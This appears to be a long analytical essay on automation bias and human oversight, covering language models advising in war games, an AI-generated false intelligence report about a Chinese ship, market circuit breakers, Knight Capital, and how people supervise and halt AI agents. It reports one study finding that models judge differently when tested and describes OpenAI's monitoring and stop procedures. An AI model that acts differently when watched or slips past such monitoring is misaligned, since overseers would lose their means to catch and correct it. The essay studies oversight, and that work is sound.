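The deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end, after which a losing side could no longer recover. They did not make the models decide faster, since a model on turn 19 of 20 went through the same steps as a model in a game without a deadline. The closest real equivalent is a government that will lose a territory on Friday unless it does something drastic, and such a government might escalate even after a week of careful thought. The finding therefore supports caution about ultimatums more than it supports the claim that short decision windows cause escalation.

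A cleaner test of whether speed causes escalation would hold the crisis constant and vary only the deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses this method to test the effect of language. Nine models advise a fictional country in a dispute over a resource. The first nine rounds are identical every time, and each model chooses only the last move, so any difference in its choice comes from the language of the question. As the subtitle suggests, asking in Japanese can change the advice.

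*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that testing can itself affect models' judgments, which is a further reason not to assume that they will behave in a war room as they do in a study.

### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

In all of these model-only studies, the model's choice took effect without a person in between. Governments say they want models to advise people, but almost no experiments test how people respond to such advice in a crisis. The RAND players commanded machines but did not consider recommendations from a language model, and Lamparth's experts did not interact with the models. Payne mentions surveys about nuclear threats that rely on automation, but these measure how people perceive a threat, not how they respond to advice.

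The missing figure is how often a leader gives way. Suppose that in 100 crises, leaders without AI would use force in 20. A model recommends force in the same 20 and in 30 others. If leaders accept the advice in a share s of the cases where they disagree with it, then

uses of force = 20 + 30s

The model adds three uses of force if people give way to it in 10% of disagreements, and 18 if they give way in 60%. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments gave way in most disagreements, but they were judging an image from memory. A president has advisers, allies and usually more than a few seconds to decide, so could give way much less often. But the rate could also be high if every adviser has read the same AI-written summary.

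An experiment could test fairly directly whether escalation comes from a shortage of time or from an AI model's advice. Teams of experienced officials would play the same simulated crisis, some with the model's advice and some without, and with either ten minutes or two hours to decide. If the advised teams used force more often than the unadvised teams only when they had ten minutes, the shortage of time would be the problem. If they did so under both time limits, the problem would be the advice, and longer deadlines would not fix it.

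### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the best-documented recent near miss, a person used a chatbot to write intelligence. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

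An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

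The military prepared to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board. Then officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, found the mistake and stopped the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

CNN's account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says that "officials" caught the error "only just before the planned operation". It does not identify them further, say how many hours or minutes were left, or explain what made them look. They might have been following a required final check, in which case the system worked, though late. But if one person acted on a hunch, the next false report may get through.

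The ship's movement probably didn't force a quick decision. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 15 nautical miles in an hour, so aircraft could have followed it while another analyst read the manifest. Unless the ship was about to reach a port where the cargo would disappear, the time limit came from the operation's schedule. The case is therefore closer to the school at Minab than to a missile approaching a warship.

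The review succeeded because the officials checked the intelligence behind the finished report, and because they or their superiors had the authority to recall a mission that had already begun. Rereading the report alone would have achieved no more than rereading the target file at Minab. A label stating that AI had identified the cargo might have prompted the same check days earlier. According to Schuler, CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

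The claim about war is harder to assess. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a serious confrontation, but Beijing might also have responded with protests and sanctions. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command involved answered CNN's questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether there had been other significant, undisclosed failures. The answer matters because one false report in ten would call for a different response from one in 10,000.

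### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The classic case of a person stopping a machine's mistake dates from 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

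Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Still, he later put the odds that the warning was real at about 50-50. He had an independent source of data and some idea of what an attack should look like, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mostly lacked.

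Petrov's case is weak evidence that a human in the loop will catch the next false alarm. With one success in one attempt, the usual 95% confidence interval for the catch rate starts at 2.5%. An early-warning service would need to dismiss 59 false alarms in a row before it could be 95% confident that its officers catch more than 95% of them. We are also more likely to hear about successes like Petrov's, because if another officer had believed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to write about it.

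Petrov did not control any missiles, either. His job was to report, and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch. They might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the attack as real. His judgment removed a danger, but nobody knows how large it was.

Every nuclear alarm so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all would have been right every time. Even a long list of successes like Petrov's therefore cannot show whether officers can tell a false alarm from a real one, which is what governments need them to do. Petrov also doubted the alarm partly because the system was new. He would have had much less reason to question it if the system had run for twenty years without a false alarm.

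## Do limits set in advance work? Evidence from markets, cyber defence and software agents

Petrov had a few minutes to judge an alarm, but trading software can send thousands of orders in a second, so nobody can approve each one. Stock exchanges have long relied on limits set in advance, and security teams and software developers now use similar ones. Experience in all three fields helps test the argument that people should set the boundaries and let the machine act within them.

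### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what happened next and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

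The fund sold through an algorithm whose main limit was a target of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an ordinary market this stops a large seller from overwhelming buyers, because the algorithm slows down when trading is thin. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second spell they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm sold faster as this volume rose, even though the volume reflected little real demand. The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size had once taken it more than five hours.

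The index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. The pause probably helped by giving other traders' programs time to place buy orders, so this was a success for an automatic limit rather than for human review. It is a single case, and prices might have recovered without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

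The pause covered the futures but not the shares of individual companies. Many firms' own automatic limits shut down their trading programs when prices moved strangely. Each shutdown was sensible for the firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares briefly sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. This undid much of the damage, though not for traders whose cheap purchases were cancelled after they had sold the shares elsewhere.

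### Automatic price limits and their side effects

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for halting trading in individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Regulators later replaced this rule, which took effect after a bad trade, with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down that blocks trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops trading across the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020.

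These limits can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do this while trading in either was halted.

A limit that everyone knows about can also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell early, which would push prices towards the limit. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't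 show how much the rule added to the fall.

### Knight Capital had staff watching but no automatic stop

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a software fault on 1 August 2012 cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares.

In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used to stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been bought or sold, and it never retested Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it sent small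 orders without stopping. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them.

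At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was also not connected to the software that sent the orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If the total had grown at a steady pace, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person to enforce the limit even with a perfect screen.

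The technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Such a procedure would have helped, because the team could have disconnected the router long before they understood the fault.

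Knight had some automatic limits, but they did not measure how much it was buying by mistake. One capped the price of an order, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. A halt based on price, which protects a market from wild prices, would also have missed most of the problem. Only 37 of the 154 affected stocks moved by more than 10% in price while Knight was responsible for most of the trading.

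An SEC rule already required brokers to have the right kind of automatic limits, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. After an earlier accident, in which leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, Knight had fixed that system without checking others. The SEC (2013) settled the case, its first under the rule, for $12 million. Knight could have tested its controls better by making a test copy of the router malfunction and seeing whether anything stopped it.

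### Cyber defence and the value of a reversible action

Network defenders have the same reason to automate as traders, because attackers now often exploit a new flaw within a day. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026) write in a report on AI safety research that new AI models have abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They want better tools for defenders, including ones for faster repairs.

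Suppose security software notices an office computer encrypting thousands of files, a common sign of an extortion attack. It can isolate the machine by blocking every network connection except one to the security team. It can also revoke the user's access by ending their sessions and disabling the account. If an analyst then finds that a backup program was encrypting the files, they can reconnect the machine and restore the account in minutes. If the software had wiped the machine, recovery would depend on having a good copy of the data.

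Reversibility matters because it determines how many false alarms an organisation can tolerate. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *A* the damage avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile if

p × A > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(A + C)

If isolating a healthy office computer costs £1,000 in lost work and immediately isolating an infected one saves £49,000, automatic isolation pays off when more than 2% of alarms are real. For a hospital server that doctors need constantly, a false alarm might also cost £49,000, so at least half the alarms would have to be real. A detector accurate enough to isolate office computers without human approval may therefore not be accurate enough to isolate the server.

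An organisation can estimate *p* before letting the software act. It can run the software for a month in a mode that only records which machines it would have isolated, then have analysts investigate those cases. The analysts should also look for attacks the software missed, because the formula leaves them out.

The calculation treats each mistake as separate, but a single bad rule can affect every machine at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand.

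A cap on how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would limit the damage from a fault like this. It would also restrain the software during a real attack that spread quickly, so the organisation has to decide which risk is more serious. Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If a system disables an account after several wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

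### How people supervise software agents

A software agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with agents built on its Claude models. Much of its evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they want to.

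New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

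This is plausible, but there is a less favourable explanation for the figures. Someone who must approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying less attention. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop, which would settle the matter.

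It is hard for people to keep approving each step at this pace. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and the median turn lasts around 45 seconds, so a user would often have only a few seconds for each action. People approve 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most of these approvals may be right, since many actions are as harmless as reading a file.

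Human involvement is also lower on more complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when instructions are vague, but an agent will not ask them when it is confident in a wrong answer.

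Some users approve a plan at the start instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. A plan limits an agent only if something, such as restricted permissions, prevents the agent from departing from it. Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing agents, starting with "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent without the password to a customer database cannot delete the database, even if its user isn't paying attention.

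People could also limit their review to actions they can't undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If irreversible actions were equally common there, a user who approved only those would make about one decision every three sessions, instead of about 40 per session. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did. This approach would also fail whenever the software misclassified an irreversible action as reversible.

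### How long it takes to stop a system

A person who interrupts an agent also needs a stop command that works quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for tracking and stopping the models running in the company's research. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

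The 35 seconds begin only when somebody has decided. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If they can't, they must pause the job. In general,

actions before the stop = actions per second × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

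An agent that acts every five seconds would take seven actions in 35 seconds and 720 in an hour. Making the halt faster would hardly change the total unless detection and decision also became faster. Even 35 seconds is long for a quicker system, since Knight, at its average pace, would have made about 52,000 more trades in that time.

OpenAI has removed the human decision in one case. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. This trigger suits automation because a connection either exists or doesn't, while deciding whether a model's behaviour is "worrying" takes judgment.

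OpenAI also chose the safer default when the situation is unclear. If staff are still unsure after 30 minutes, the job pauses, and if the central system fails, model output stops. OpenAI can accept these interruptions because pausing a training run wastes money and time but rarely endangers anyone.

### How far a weapon or a crisis meets the conditions

Limits set in advance work best when software can reliably measure the trigger, stopping is safe, and people can undo whatever happened before the stop. Military systems meet these conditions unevenly.

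| System | Possible trigger | If it stops | Can people undo its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading software | Size of the firm's position | The firm may be left with unwanted shares | Partly, by cancelling trades |
| Coding agent | Attempt to use a forbidden tool | The work waits | Usually |
| Missile defence | Time, area or number of shots | Incoming missiles may get through | No |
| Planned strike on a building | Age of the target's data | The building usually stays where it is | No |

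Whether a limit takes effect before or after the first harm matters more for weapons than for trades, because nobody can reverse a death. A limit triggered by accumulated harm, like a cap on losses, prevents only later mistakes. A cap of two missiles an hour would not have saved the Tornado that the Patriot battery destroyed in 2003 with its first mistaken shot. A limit that blocks an action beforehand can prevent irreversible harm. The rule on outdated targets that would have spared the school at Minab is one such limit, and software could enforce it by comparing a date with a deadline, without judging what a building is.

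Missile defence is harder because software can easily measure time and area but cannot always tell a missile from a friendly jet. A battery also cannot safely shut down when a target is unclear, because that would leave the people behind it undefended. The remaining option is to limit where and when automatic fire is turned on, as Phalanx crews already do, and to keep friendly aircraft out of that area.

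A crisis between two states has no equivalent of a market's exchange, which can stop both sides at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar distinction for companies. An organisation can stop all of its own agents, but once they deal with other organisations' agents it depends on shared rules, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. The position of rival armed forces is mostly like that of agents on the open internet.

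One side can still limit its own automatic responses. In the earlier model of a clash, each response was *r* times as strong as the one before. If the two sides have different ratios, each exchange (one response from each side) multiplies the strength by r₁ × r₂. If one side caps its responses at 80% of the last attack and the other replies at 120%, the multiplier is 0.96, and the clash slowly fades even though only one side shows restraint. If the other side replies at 150%, the multiplier is 1.2 and the clash grows.

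Such a cap needs a measure of how strong an attack was, which is much harder to get than a share price. It may also encourage attacks, because an opponent who knows that each reply will be weaker than the attack has less to fear. A government could keep the cap secret, but then it would not reassure the other side.

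## Can training, interface design or added time restore real review?

Some decisions will still go to people, however well an organisation sets its limits in advance. The organisation can train those people, change what they see, lighten their workload or give them longer to decide. Few researchers have tested these remedies on working staff, and the best evidence from such tests comes from airport baggage screening. Most of the other experiments used students or volunteers. Two American proposals would add time to military decisions, through a five-second minimum and through checkpoints as a conflict escalates, but neither includes test results.

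### Planted threats in airport baggage

People miss more targets when targets are rare. This is a problem for anyone who reviews an accurate system, because nearly everything it recommends is right. Airport screeners have the same problem when they search X-ray images of bags for weapons, because they rarely see a real bomb or gun. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners report something suspicious, the software immediately shows them whether it was planted.

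In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items shown to 728 professional screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners caught 79% of the real items, and those who found more of the planted images also caught more of the real items. Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are likely to catch real ones.

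It is less clear whether the planted images made the screeners better at the job. Detection of these images rose over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the pictures, about a third of which look artificial according to an earlier study. They also found planted images more often than smuggled items, so the scores overstated how well they detected real smuggling. These screeners searched the images themselves, without a machine's recommendation to accept or reject.

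Buser and colleagues found that scoring one screener with a reliability of 0.7 took roughly 100 planted images. At that reliability, 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences between them. A score that decides whether someone needs retraining should reach at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. At this airport, 2.9% of bags had a planted image, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. At the same rate, an officer who reviewed 200 recommendations per shift would need 17 shifts. An air-defence crew that rarely sees a threat could review enough cases only in a simulator.

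### Breaks and lighter workloads

European rules require screeners to take a ten-minute break or switch to another task after examining X-ray images for 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes two tests of longer sessions, both with professional screeners. In the first, 71 screeners examined images for an hour in a laboratory, some with breaks every 20 minutes and some without. Detection did not fall in either group, though those without breaks reported more distress.

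In the second test, which ran for four months at a working airport, 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they examined many images per minute. As a session went on, they also made decisions slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. In an earlier field study, detection similarly fell by two percentage points when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

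These results suggest that a cap on the number of cases per minute would help more than a shorter shift. But the screeners in the airport study could stop when they felt tired, and did so after 35 minutes on average, so they might have performed worse in compulsory hour-long sessions. Both remedies also need more staff. Keeping one console running with 20 minutes on and ten off takes one and a half people, and halving each person's caseload doubles the number of people needed. In a sudden attack, a cap on caseload helps only if more reviewers are available or some of the cases can wait.

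### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Training adds no time to the decision itself. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training on 24 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). Software raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the software could fail. Half also experienced two failures in training, in which something broke and no alarm sounded.

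In the main test, the software first stayed silent during the tenth fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. When the software stayed silent again three faults later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group missed the fault. The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training, but in a weapon system that first failure could kill people.

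The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Practice with missing alarms made no difference. Most of those who accepted the diagnosis had not checked all the readings they needed, but a fifth had checked them all and still followed the software. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had trained on wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but were no better at watching for faults when the software gave no alarm. A training programme therefore has to include each kind of failure. Teaching an air-defence crew to question false alarms may not prepare it for a missile that triggers no alarm.

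The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Given Bahner's results, training could still reduce some errors without preventing the bias altogether. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but Kahn and colleagues could not show that training was the reason.

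### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If reviewers anchor on a recommendation, an organisation can hide it until they have recorded their own judgment. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a measure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think a case through. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least useful to the staff who most need them.

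In a related method, reviewers consider why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which this significantly reduced overreliance, though people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. In practice, busy staff look for ways around frustrating steps that slow them down. They might type the same first judgment every time just to reveal the AI's answer.

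The method is also slow. Suppose an analyst needs 40 seconds to judge a case unaided and 10 seconds to compare that judgment with the recommendation. The analyst can handle 72 cases an hour, compared with 360 for someone who spends only 10 seconds reading each recommendation. That pace may be acceptable for planned strikes, but a 50-second review cannot fit into a 15-second decision window.

People may also give their own judgment less weight when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, time pressure made participants give the AI's answer more weight, though it did not make automation bias more frequent. The added weight probably made their errors larger when the AI was wrong.

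### Independent evidence instead of longer explanations

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the software explain its recommendations. *AI Watchdog* reports five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In other research, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation, so a longer one takes more time to read without revealing whether the data are right.

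Evidence from another source worked better in a Canadian military experiment. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers played an infantry soldier who had to shoot enemies but not friends. They did this under three conditions: without help, with a rifle-mounted device that lit up when the target carried a friendly transponder, and with a map of friendly soldiers' positions. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends.

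The aids were useful because the information came from the friendly soldiers and took only a glance to read. But an unlit device meant only that the target had not identified itself as a friend. Neither a civilian nor a soldier with a broken transponder, like the Tornado's in 2003, would light it up.

Showing a system's uncertainty as a single number may not help reviewers much. If a system is right in 94% of the cases it scores at 94%, about three of every 50 such recommendations will be wrong, and the reviewer can't tell from the score which three. In Lamparth's crisis game, experts showed no sign of changing their decisions when they learned that a weapon was less accurate. A more useful display would show the weak point, so that the reviewer knows what to check. For example, it could state that the radio signal matches an attack boat but that nobody has confirmed it comes from the boat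 in the picture.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people or on "platforms", such as ships and vehicles, when the decision isn't urgent. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles, and commanders could waive it for operational need. Commanders could also require longer reviews when civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

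ARI chose five seconds as a compromise, based on research on drivers who take over from an automated car. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It sets the upper bound at ten seconds, when it says waiting starts to have real drawbacks.

The lower part of this range is close to what Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) found in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the surrounding cars. Participants' accuracy about the number and positions of the cars stopped improving somewhere between seven and 12 seconds, while their accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20.

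These people only had to remember where four or six cars were. Deciding whether a machine had misidentified one of them would presumably take longer. Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers taking over needed at least eight seconds' notice to match drivers who had been in control throughout at spotting a hidden pedestrian hazard. Takeover times also vary widely around the average. In research by Eriksson and Stanton, described by the trade publication EE World, drivers who were in no danger took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over.

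The ten-second ceiling has a weaker basis. ARI's description matches the second experiment by Bryant and Smith, in which the map showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Participants shot significantly more friendly soldiers with the delayed map, even when they knew about the delay. But only the map data was delayed. Participants did not have to wait before shooting, so the result does not show that waiting ten seconds does harm. Bryant and Smith also called their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and tested no other delay. The experiment is still relevant to any mandatory pause, because if the display stops updating during the five seconds, the operator will approve an attack based on old positions.

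A five-second minimum allows a reaction, or one quick check that the operator has prepared in advance. In ARI's example, an intelligence officer sees a 94% score for an attack boat and has no time to ask whether an intercepted radio signal really comes from that boat, or whether the software has any prior data on that type of hull. Five more seconds would let the officer notice a warning already on the screen, but not call another ship or open the original intercept. An operator who is already following the situation might use the time well, but one looking up from another task probably could not.

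The rule would also have made little difference in the cases that prompted much of the concern. The Israeli officer who described approving Lavender's targets spent about 20 seconds on each, four times the proposed minimum. At five seconds each, one person could lawfully approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. If three recommendations appear together and their clocks run at the same time, the operator could spend less than two seconds on each. To prevent this, the rule would have to start each clock only after the operator has dealt with the previous recommendation.

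ARI also cites the Tornado shootdown and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time to respond at about a minute, which weakens the case for a five-second minimum. ARI concedes that the minimum would not necessarily have prevented the accident, and fairly describes it as making a fix possible. The rule would stop a machine from firing on a person the instant it made a recommendation, with little downside, but a non-urgent decision to kill someone can usually wait much longer than five seconds.

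### Why a delay alone may change nothing

If the screen doesn't change during a mandatory pause, the reviewer will usually make the same decision at the end as at the beginning. A longer look can help people take in more of a complicated picture, as it did in the traffic experiment. Once they have taken it in, further waiting helps only if new information arrives or they find some themselves.

Iran Air 655 shows how slowly new information can arrive. The airliner climbed to about 13,000 feet in seven minutes, an average of roughly 30 feet a second. At that rate it would have gained about 150 feet in five seconds, which a busy officer could easily overlook, and nearly 1,900 feet in a minute, enough to make a report that it was descending look plainly wrong.

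The value of a delay can be written as

extra errors caught = E × a × b

where E is the number of wrong recommendations that would otherwise get through, a is the share for which revealing information becomes available during the delay, and b is the share of those in which the reviewer notices it and acts. Suppose 50 wrong recommendations would get through and reviewers act on half of the revealing information they receive. If five seconds brings such information in 4% of cases, the pause catches one error. If ten minutes and a second source bring it in 60%, they catch 15. An organisation that adds a delay should therefore specify what the reviewer must do with it, such as calling the carrier or opening a recent satellite image.

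### Human checkpoints as a conflict escalates

An armed force could pause for human review only on the most dangerous decisions instead of slowing every one. Annett and Giordano, writing for an institute at the US National Defense University, propose mandatory human approval at "defined escalation thresholds", along with records that an auditor can check. Commanders would adjust the machine's autonomy to the mission. They would involve people more in high-risk situations and could allow more autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent operations.

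An escalating crisis is often both high-risk and urgent, and the proposal does not explain which rule should then apply. It also leaves others to define the thresholds, which could include the first attack on another country's territory, the first attack on a ship with a crew, or more than a certain number of shots in an hour. Software can count shots reliably, but it may not recognise that a ship has a crew, and so could pass that checkpoint without stopping.

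Gradual escalation could also avoid review. Suppose a commander must approve any response more than 50% stronger than the attack before it. If each response is 20% stronger than the last, none triggers the rule, yet after four responses the fighting is twice as intense. The threshold should therefore apply to the change since the crisis began as well as the change since the last attack.

Checkpoints save a lot of review time in calm conditions. If a system takes 600 actions an hour and 1% cross a threshold, one person can spend ten minutes on each of the six. But if a crisis raises the share to 5%, the force needs five people to handle 30 reviews an hour. The reviewers have to be on duty before the crisis, when they may appear to have nothing to do.

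Unlike an automatic trading pause, a checkpoint stops only one side, so people could die while that side waits for a commander. A force could test checkpoints by running the same simulated crisis with and without them, then comparing how far the fighting escalated and how many losses the force took.

### How to tell whether review is real

Organisations often use the rejection rate as evidence of oversight. That rate depends on the system's error rate (*e*) and on the shares of wrong (*h*) and correct (*f*) recommendations that reviewers reject.

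rejection rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Two very different offices can therefore report the same figure for 1,000 recommendations:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 19 | 12 |
| Correct ones rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong ones approved | 1 | 188 |

Office A has an accurate system and excellent reviewers, while Office B lets almost every error through. An organisation can tell the two apart by planting errors to estimate *h* and having a separate team recheck a random sample of decisions to estimate *e* and *f*.

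It needs both *h* and *f* because people can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. Psychologists separate ability from caution with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

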